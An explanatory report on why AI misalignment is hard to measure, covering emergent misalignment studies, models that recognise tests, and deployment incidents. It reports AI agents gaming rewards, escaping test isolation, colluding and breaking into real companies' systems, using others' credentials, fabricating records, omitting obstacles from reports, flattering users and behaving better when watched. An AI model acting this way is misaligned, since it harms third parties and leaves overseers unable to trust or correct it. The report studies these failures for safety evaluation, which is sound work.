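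After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authority. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and its successor, Astra, in none. Even 300 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 1%. In a more natural simulation, based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The two results cover different behaviours, but a developer who saw only the first would expect a far larger improvement than the second found. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

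### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a new purpose. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can change the model's behavior well beyond the intended task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, the model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

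The experimenters created this shift themselves, since few developers would knowingly train a model on insecure code alone. Later studies produced the same effect with bad medical or financial advice and with reinforcement learning that rewarded exploiting loopholes. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a general "bad character" the model learned in pretraining. Others attribute the effect to the intentions that the training examples imply, or to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data, so researchers cannot use the existing results to choose between them.

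Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways to predict the effect. They fine-tuned models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, on several narrow data sets. In most cases, the better a model fitted its narrow training data, the more misaligned its answers to other questions became. They then tried different learning-rate schedules while training on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that fitted the data equally well and was meaningfully better aligned on other questions.

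They could also partly predict which questions the fine-tuned model would answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations as it read each test question. A regression on these activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning. The regression has to be fitted to answers the fine-tuned model has already given, so a developer could use it to extend test results to new questions but would still have to fine-tune the model first.

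### Harmless examples that cause harm elsewhere

Filtering out bad examples is not always enough to prevent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. Similarly, in earlier work, fine-tuning on harmless data made models fulfil more unsafe requests.

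Advice can also be right in one context and wrong in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples such as advising scientists to keep their research data so that others can repeat the work. They then asked the models about situations where the same advice would be wrong, such as how a mobile app should handle its users' private data. They used two other data sets in the same way. One was about choosing farm animals by sex, and the questions that followed were about equality between people. The other described dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, and the questions were about human safety.

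Each data set had 1,000 training examples, written by a language model and screened for bad advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the matching test questions before and after fine-tuning, according to an LLM judge.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
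| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

Researchers would have missed most of this with the questions they normally use to detect emergent misalignment, because none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to those questions more than 2% of the time. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates, but they stayed well above their starting values, so shared vocabulary explains only part of the effect.

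These rates do not show how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects, because the researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training prompts and then made them more challenging. To get closer to ordinary practice, they selected 391 examples from the Dolly data set whose answers pick the best or worst of several options. One asks which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. A matching test question asks which applicants to avoid if you don't want to hire someone unreliable, and lists groups such as older and disabled people. Training on the selected examples caused more unfair answers than training on 391 random ones, but the researchers had still designed the test questions to match the training examples.

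The remedies worked only when they targeted the affected domain. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the privacy failures, but adding 50 good answers to privacy questions returned the failure rate on other privacy questions to about its starting level. Putting good examples from the right domain in the prompt also removed nearly all the failures in most cases. A general instruction to pay attention to context helped a little with privacy but sometimes made the other problems worse. A developer would therefore have to know which domain was at risk, and the experiments don't show how to identify it in advance.

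### Why reported rates of misalignment differ

How often a model gives misaligned answers depends on the prompts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. On 168 prompts, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. On nine other prompts, with the same judge and scoring rules, the rates were 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%. The nine came from a set of prompts to which the medical model had already given at least one clearly misaligned answer, which probably explains much of the difference.

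The rate also depends on what counts as a valid answer. Fine-tuning can make a model incoherent, so researchers usually have the judge score coherence separately. Haseeb and Tahir counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored at least 70 out of 100 for coherence, while Domingues and colleagues set the threshold at 50. Excluding incoherent answers from the denominator also raises the rate. The financial model gave 73 misaligned answers out of 144, or 50.7%, but only 118 answers were coherent, so the rate among coherent answers is 62%.

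Domingues and colleagues cite earlier research in which the rate changed substantially when different judges or thresholds scored identical answers. Their own benchmark, EMERGE, replaces the single rate with scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. It compares each fine-tuned model with the original and leaves out questions from the training domain. For a behaviour with a rate of r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the score is

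(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the model used up. For instance, a rise in deception from 60% to 80% gives a score of 0.5.

The researchers fine-tuned each of eight open models on 13 data sets and also asked the models eight standard questions from the original study. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to these questions 0% of the time on average, yet their discrimination score was 0.18. The rate of misaligned answers was a fairly good measure of how much a model had changed overall, but not of how it had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

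Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost knowledge. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may explain why its behaviour hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed, so Gemma-3-12B (0.220) and Qwen3-32B (0.197) could easily swap ranks in a second run.

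### Attempts to prevent emergent misalignment

According to Domingues and colleagues, the remedies researchers have tried during training reduce emergent misalignment but don't remove it. Some only hide it, so the model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when the setting changes again to prompts that contain certain cues.

Haseeb and Tahir searched their three fine-tuned models for the attention heads, components that move information between words, that contributed most to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. When they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model, misalignment on the nine prompts fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports, and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Replacing randomly chosen heads had little effect.

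The shared heads suggest that a fix for one kind of bad advice might partly work for another. But all three models came from the same small original model, and the experiment used only nine prompts. It does not show whether the same approach would work for another architecture, or for harmless data whose effects stay within one domain. In the study by Bakman and colleagues, the internal directions associated with misalignment were nearly unrelated across the three domains, so that problem may have no single general fix.

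### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently because a prompt looks like a test, even when its task and training are the same. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers can check for it by asking the model whether it is being tested, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or looking for the distinction in its activations.

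*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some of its tests. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

Li and colleagues showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked which were which. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Part of the signal came from the style of the model that wrote the transcript. All the judges tended to see conversations with Claude as more like real use, and the model family still affected the results after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages.

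Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the written output of six open models with their activations. The activations distinguished honesty-test questions from ordinary conversations, but the models rarely mentioned being tested, and when they did, it was not on the prompts with the most test-like activations. However, the two kinds of prompt also differ in subject and format, which the activations may partly reflect.

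Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real programming sessions. Forkast gives a figure from Apollo Research for GPT-6 Astra. The table below collects the results. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

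| Measurement | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, by Li and colleagues | 12 commercial and open models | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Activations, by Heidari and colleagues | Six open models | AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer |
| Possible remarks about being tested, by Heidari and colleagues | The same six | 0.2% to 6.1% of answers |
| Awareness in Apollo Research's tests | GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort | 41.1% of samples |
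| Remarks in the reasoning, by Hsu and Arnesen | Six OpenAI models | 57.0% to 83.7% in the test, 4.6% to 23.5% in real use |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the tests and definitions differ. A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as reporting that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, although other analyses suggested that it could often tell tests from real use.

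Evaluation awareness also seems to spread quickly between developers. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the US level within a few months.

### How recognition distorts a test result

Let a be the share of test prompts that a model recognises, f_r its failure rate on those prompts, and f_u its failure rate on the others. The test measures

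a · f_r + (1 − a) · f_u

Suppose the model never fails when it recognises a test but fails 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts, its measured failure rate is 2%. If it mistakes only 10% of real requests for tests, its failure rate after release is 9%. A larger test of the same kind would only measure the 2% more precisely.

Knowing a, the share of prompts the model recognises as tests, would help only a little. If the measured failure rate is 2% and a = 80%, the failure rate on unrecognised prompts could be anything from 0% to 2%/0.2 = 10%. If a = 98%, it could be anything up to 100%. Heidari and colleagues mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

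The formula matters only if recognition changes behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little effect on reasoning models' behaviour when the models say they are being tested. Other experiments have found large effects. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study in which researchers gave ten models a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

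An informal experiment suggests that the effect can change between versions of one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a forbidden shortcut. Adding a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark lowered the rate of shortcuts from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1, but from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. The post describes its results as very tentative, and the comparison covers one task. In this experiment and the one with ten models, the researchers told the models about the test or the monitoring. A model that has to infer this from the prompt may react less strongly.

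In Hsu and Arnesen's study, by contrast, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real sessions, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warnings themselves as an attack.

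These guesses were not assigned at random, so the cases where a model guessed correctly may also have been easier. Hsu and Arnesen also say they matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Even so, a developer cannot assume that recognition always makes a model look safer, and cannot correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the measured failure rate.

### Making tests harder to recognise

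Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real use. OpenAI does this with anonymised conversations, but it has to simulate the responses of any tools the model calls, and Infobae reports that inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal the test. More capable models notice such details more easily, so a new model may recognise a test that its predecessor did not, and developers have to check again with each one.

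Researchers can also alter the activations associated with recognising a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its activations made it behave during a test as it did with real users. The researchers had trained in this difference, so they knew what to look for. Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model behaves when it does not recognise a test, so it is harder to tell whether the adjustment has worked. Outside evaluators usually cannot try this on commercial models because they lack access to the activations.

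OpenAI also gives other AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these auditors found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating records without telling the user. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the findings depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often these failures occur in real use. To estimate that, a developer has to examine what the model does after release.

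## What deployed systems have shown

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a model from ChatGPT four days after starting its release, because users' conversations had revealed a fault that the company's tests had missed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) had broken into other organisations' computer systems during the two companies' own tests. Most of these tests ran without the safeguards that protect released products. The published accounts describe real behaviour that no researcher set out to produce, but its causes are harder to establish than in an experiment.

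### An update that flattered users

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please the user is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A user who writes that the official paracetamol limit is too cautious may click thumbs-up on a reply that agrees. If the user would regret that click on reflection, it is label noise, and the noise is systematic, so collecting more clicks would not average it out. If the user would stand by the click, their preference conflicts with OpenAI's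 written guidelines, which discourage sycophancy.

The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that difference by 0.4 points. After any one change, the honest answer still scores 0.6 points higher, but after all three it scores 0.2 points lower.

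OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and its automatic evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new model and compared their reactions with other users'. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward signal, so it shared that signal's bias. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive.

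The case is strong evidence that a model with an obvious fault can pass a developer's usual tests, but weaker evidence about what caused the fault. OpenAI gives no results from training the same update without the clicks, or from training it again with another seed, so it is unknown how much each change contributed.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also decided that problems such as deception or unreliability could block a release even if they were hard to quantify and the A/B results were good. Restoring the old version did not settle which personality the model should have. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all.

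### Agents that attacked another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Many of them found ways to reach the internet and contact one another, and some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

OpenAI invited three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. An internal research model, which OpenAI had not planned to release, produced most of the activity.

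Agents with unrelated tasks unexpectedly cooperated. They divided up work, and some risked their own tasks to get information for the group. Others read the same messages and declined to take part, writing that the attack was unethical. Agents running on the same few models behaved in opposite ways, depending on their tasks, what they had read and chance.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. OpenAI traced some of these to training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, because the score measured only whether the result was correct. OpenAI also found that attempts to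 get around restrictions became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model.

The evaluation also differed from training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and the improvised message board was not a situation they normally met. Some models had learned to communicate unofficially during training, but only in rare cases. So there were at least two sources of uncertainty, because the reward left out part of what OpenAI wanted and the new setting made that omission matter more.

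Impossible tasks probably contributed too. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents that reasoned more were also more likely to use the board.

The two investigations differ on the motive. OpenAI says a main motive was to look up solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI also describes this mistake, but the difference in emphasis matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions more securely would not have stopped agents that already had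 them.

OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do. In later tests, which OpenAI calls preliminary, the production instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to break into other systems, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. If the rate without them were 10%, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.1%, or 1,000 cases in a million similar sessions.

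OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using knowledge of the incident, so this result does not show how well the system would detect a different kind of failure.

People had also seen warning signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Better predictions of the models' behaviour might have prevented the incident, but so might a quicker response to what staff had already observed.

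### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests.

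Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500 across all runs, but estimating how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it comes across one would require knowing how many runs gave it that opportunity. Four of the six runs came from the same test, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

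| Model | Runs | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model, the newest of the three | 1 | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that it was not a controlled comparison. The caution is justified because only one of the six runs ended with the model stopping for this reason. That was the newest model's only run, and there was a one-in-six chance of picking it at random. The models also faced different scenarios with different evidence.

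In these incidents the models mistook the real world for a test, which is the reverse of the usual problem of evaluation awareness. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The false instructions explain why the models started attacking real systems, but they explain less fully why Opus 4.7 continued after its own reasoning had identified the target as real. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whether or not it believed it was in a test.

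By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Monitoring after release can likewise miss failures that the people affected do not recognise.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never exceeded its authority in the test that OpenAI built after the July incident. By the end of September, OpenAI had dropped the planned release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the decision to internal testing. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model did not stay within its authorisation or tell users what work it had done as well as the company wanted.

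A developer cannot assume that an updated model will keep its predecessor's good behaviour. OpenAI's stated reason for its decision is consistent with several explanations of why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. A change in the data or rewards could have caused it, as could chance in training. The new model may also have behaved no worse than GPT-6 Astra but failed a stricter standard.

In October, OpenAI released a cheaper model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations. This does not show how GPT-6.1 Terra compares with either version of Astra.

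OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes the similar scores less reassuring.

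GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public, so nobody can compare its test results with its behaviour in use. The GPT-4o update showed that tests can be too favourable. But if tests are too strict and a developer cancels a model that would have behaved well, no incident will reveal the mistake.

### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Pooling all the runs gives a rate of about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%. But the runs came from different models, so this average may not describe any of them. For example, if two models had each completed 61 runs and all 10 failures came from one of them, its rate would be 16% and the other's would be 0%.

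A rate of 0% in a test still leaves room for failures. If a model fails with probability p on each test, independently, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, by the statistical rule of three (3 divided by the number of tests). At that rate, it would fail 3,000 times in a million sessions.

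| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 54,000 | 0.0056% | 56 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the limit. But even one failure in a million sessions matters at the scale of ChatGPT. If each of its 500 million weekly users in 2025 had one session a week, that rate would produce 500 failures a week.

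Comparing two models on rare failures also takes many tests. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, which is large by the standards of alignment research. Yet a model that failed on one task in 10,000 would fail only about five times, on average, in a simulation of that size. A model that failed half as often would fail about three times, and chance could easily produce that difference.

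The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose 1,000 clean tests consist of ten tasks repeated 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the task. The developer then has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 26%. The assumption also fails when agents communicate. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents joined one attack after reading one another's messages, so 1,000 clean runs of isolated agents would have provided little evidence about what they would do together.

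The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose a model exceeds its authority on 5% of impossible tasks and never on other tasks. If only two of the developer's 1,000 tests are impossible, the model has a 90% chance of passing them all. If 10% of the tasks it receives after release are impossible, it will exceed its authority on 0.5% of all tasks, or 5,000 in a million, which is above the limit the rule gave.

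A developer can also undermine the rule by choosing among models. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a set. If a developer trains 20 such models, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the developer could then release that model even though it is no safer than the others. To avoid this, the developer can test the chosen model again on new tasks. Each later update also needs its own tests, since a clean result for GPT-6 Astra put no limit on the failure rate of GPT-6.1 Astra.

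### Why incidents rarely settle the cause

Published incidents cannot provide a failure rate, because companies decide what to look for and what to disclose. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many sessions the documented ones were drawn from. A company that searches its records carefully will also report more incidents than one that does not, even if their models behave equally well.

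Outside investigators depend on the company's cooperation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI restricted the period METR and Redwood could examine. Wijk and colleagues give the limits as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, so the claim that training had rewarded similar behaviour rests on OpenAI's own analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

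The investigators also disclose their own conflict of interest. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

Even a complete record of an incident covers only what happened under one set of conditions. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The attack might have required all three, or two might have been enough. To find out, OpenAI would have to add or remove each condition separately and test each of the eight possible combinations several times.

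| Case | Suggested cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | User ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward | Train the update with and without each change, using several seeds |
| Hugging Face attack | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents | Repeat the evaluation in secure isolation, removing one factor at a time |
| Claude's access to real systems | Instructions that wrongly said there was no internet | Repeat the scenarios on simulated targets, with accurate and inaccurate instructions |

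OpenAI's test of its production safeguards was a partial comparison of this kind, since it measured the effect of changing the instructions and software around the model. It showed that the safeguards can suppress the behaviour, but not which part of training produced it. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Investigators could then test some explanations on the existing models, but they would still need new training runs to find out whether a particular reward or a chance event in training caused the behaviour.

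## Surveys and records of changing social norms

A chatbot trained in 1996 to give the majority view on moral questions would, if left unchanged, have contradicted most Americans on same-sex marriage by 2011. In 1996, 27% of American adults told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid. The share was 53% in 2011, 71% in 2023 and 68% in 2025.

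A developer who looks only at a national average can also miss changes within groups. The 3-point fall in national support after 2023 could be due to chance in a poll of about 1,000 people, but support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025.

### Differences between groups

A survey taken at one time can show how groups differ, but not whether anyone has changed their mind. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes such a survey. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, often controversial ones, and scored up to four models' replies to each opening message. Ghafouri and colleagues later searched these scores for inconsistencies.

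A model's rank depended on who judged it and what they had asked. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa, Llama-7B seven places lower among those from Asia, and PaLM 2 four places lower among those from the US. Some of these differences may be noise, because random samples of 100 participants also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

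In the US sample, even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others chosen at random, compared with the 25% expected if all models were equally popular. When 100 white participants, rather than 100 representative ones, picked one model for everyone, the US population as a whole was at least as well off, but non-white participants were worse off.

The participants were all English-speaking online workers, and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. If the survey were repeated, the results could differ only because the mix of participants had changed. Suppose 80% of group X and 30% of group Y want a chatbot to state the paracetamol limit. A sample split evenly between the groups would show 55% support, and a later sample with 70% from group X would show 65%, even if nobody had changed their mind. To detect a change of norms, the developer would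 have to compare the same groups over time, or preferably the same people.

### New laws and revised guidelines

A change to the EU's AI Act could have made an existing image generator illegal overnight, without any change to its weights. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists the practices that the Act prohibited from February 2025, such as social scoring and emotion detection at work. None of the eight concerns sexual images. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), a further ban took effect on 2 December 2026 for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

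Public opinion probably did not change on the day the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes took effect. *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a UA.News article relaying a Politico report, says the ban followed international outrage when the chatbot Grok briefly generated such images of real people. People seem to have applied an old objection to something that AI had made easy. The law's date is also a poor guide to when practice changed. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU on the first day.

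Even a detailed law leaves developers with decisions to make. UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes* explains that consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and that providers of image-editing tools must limit the risk of abuse, for instance by filtering content and blocking requests. The European Commission's guidelines for applying the ban were still drafts when it took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

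Developers also revise their own rules. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024. In October 2025 it extended the rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania. Anthropic published a constitution, a list of principles for its Claude models, in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind the principles. Neither revision is evidence that society's norms had changed, because a company may revise its rules after an incident or new research, or because it wants a different product.

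The same disagreement over a model's answer can therefore have three different explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Norms changed | People who once wanted chatbots to withhold dose figures now want them to give the figures | Repeated surveys of the same groups |
| Groups differ | Nurses want the figure and worried parents want a referral, in both years | One survey with enough people from each group |
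| The developer changed its policy | The company starts giving the figure, although opinion has not moved | Dated versions of its rules |

Retraining on the latest majority view might suit the first case, but in the second it would impose one group's preference on the other. In the third, old preference labels may conflict with the new policy even if the people who gave them have not changed their minds.

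### Alignment as an incomplete contract

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what should happen in every situation. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, argue that training a language model creates a contract of this kind. Their argument has five steps:

1. The developer or user is a principal, who wants something done, and the model is the agent that does it. The contract between them consists of the model's action and the reward for it.
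2. A complete contract would set the right reward for every response to every prompt. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every case or turn all their values into numbers.
3. Where the reward leaves a gap, training can favour behaviour that nobody wanted, such as long answers that only look helpful.
4. People face the same problem with one another. They manage because social norms, markets and legal institutions settle much of what their contracts leave out.
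5. Developers should therefore draw on similar sources, such as data about local norms, methods for balancing groups' interests, and written principles.

The second step is hard to dispute, because a model that chooses among 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵⁰ possible responses of just 50 tokens. A general rule covers more cases than a list, but someone still has to interpret it. "No harmful bias", for example, leaves "harmful" and "bias" undefined.

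The fourth step is a weaker guide to what developers should do. A court can hear both sides when two companies disagree about a gap in their contract, but a model responds immediately when a user's request falls into a gap in the reward, using whatever rule it happened to learn. D'Amour and colleagues showed that this rule can depend on the random seed. Data about norms would fill some gaps, such as whether to suggest a bar to a user in a place that prohibits alcohol, but not others. Stańczak and colleagues deliberately leave out the technical details, so their paper does not test how well any of this would work.

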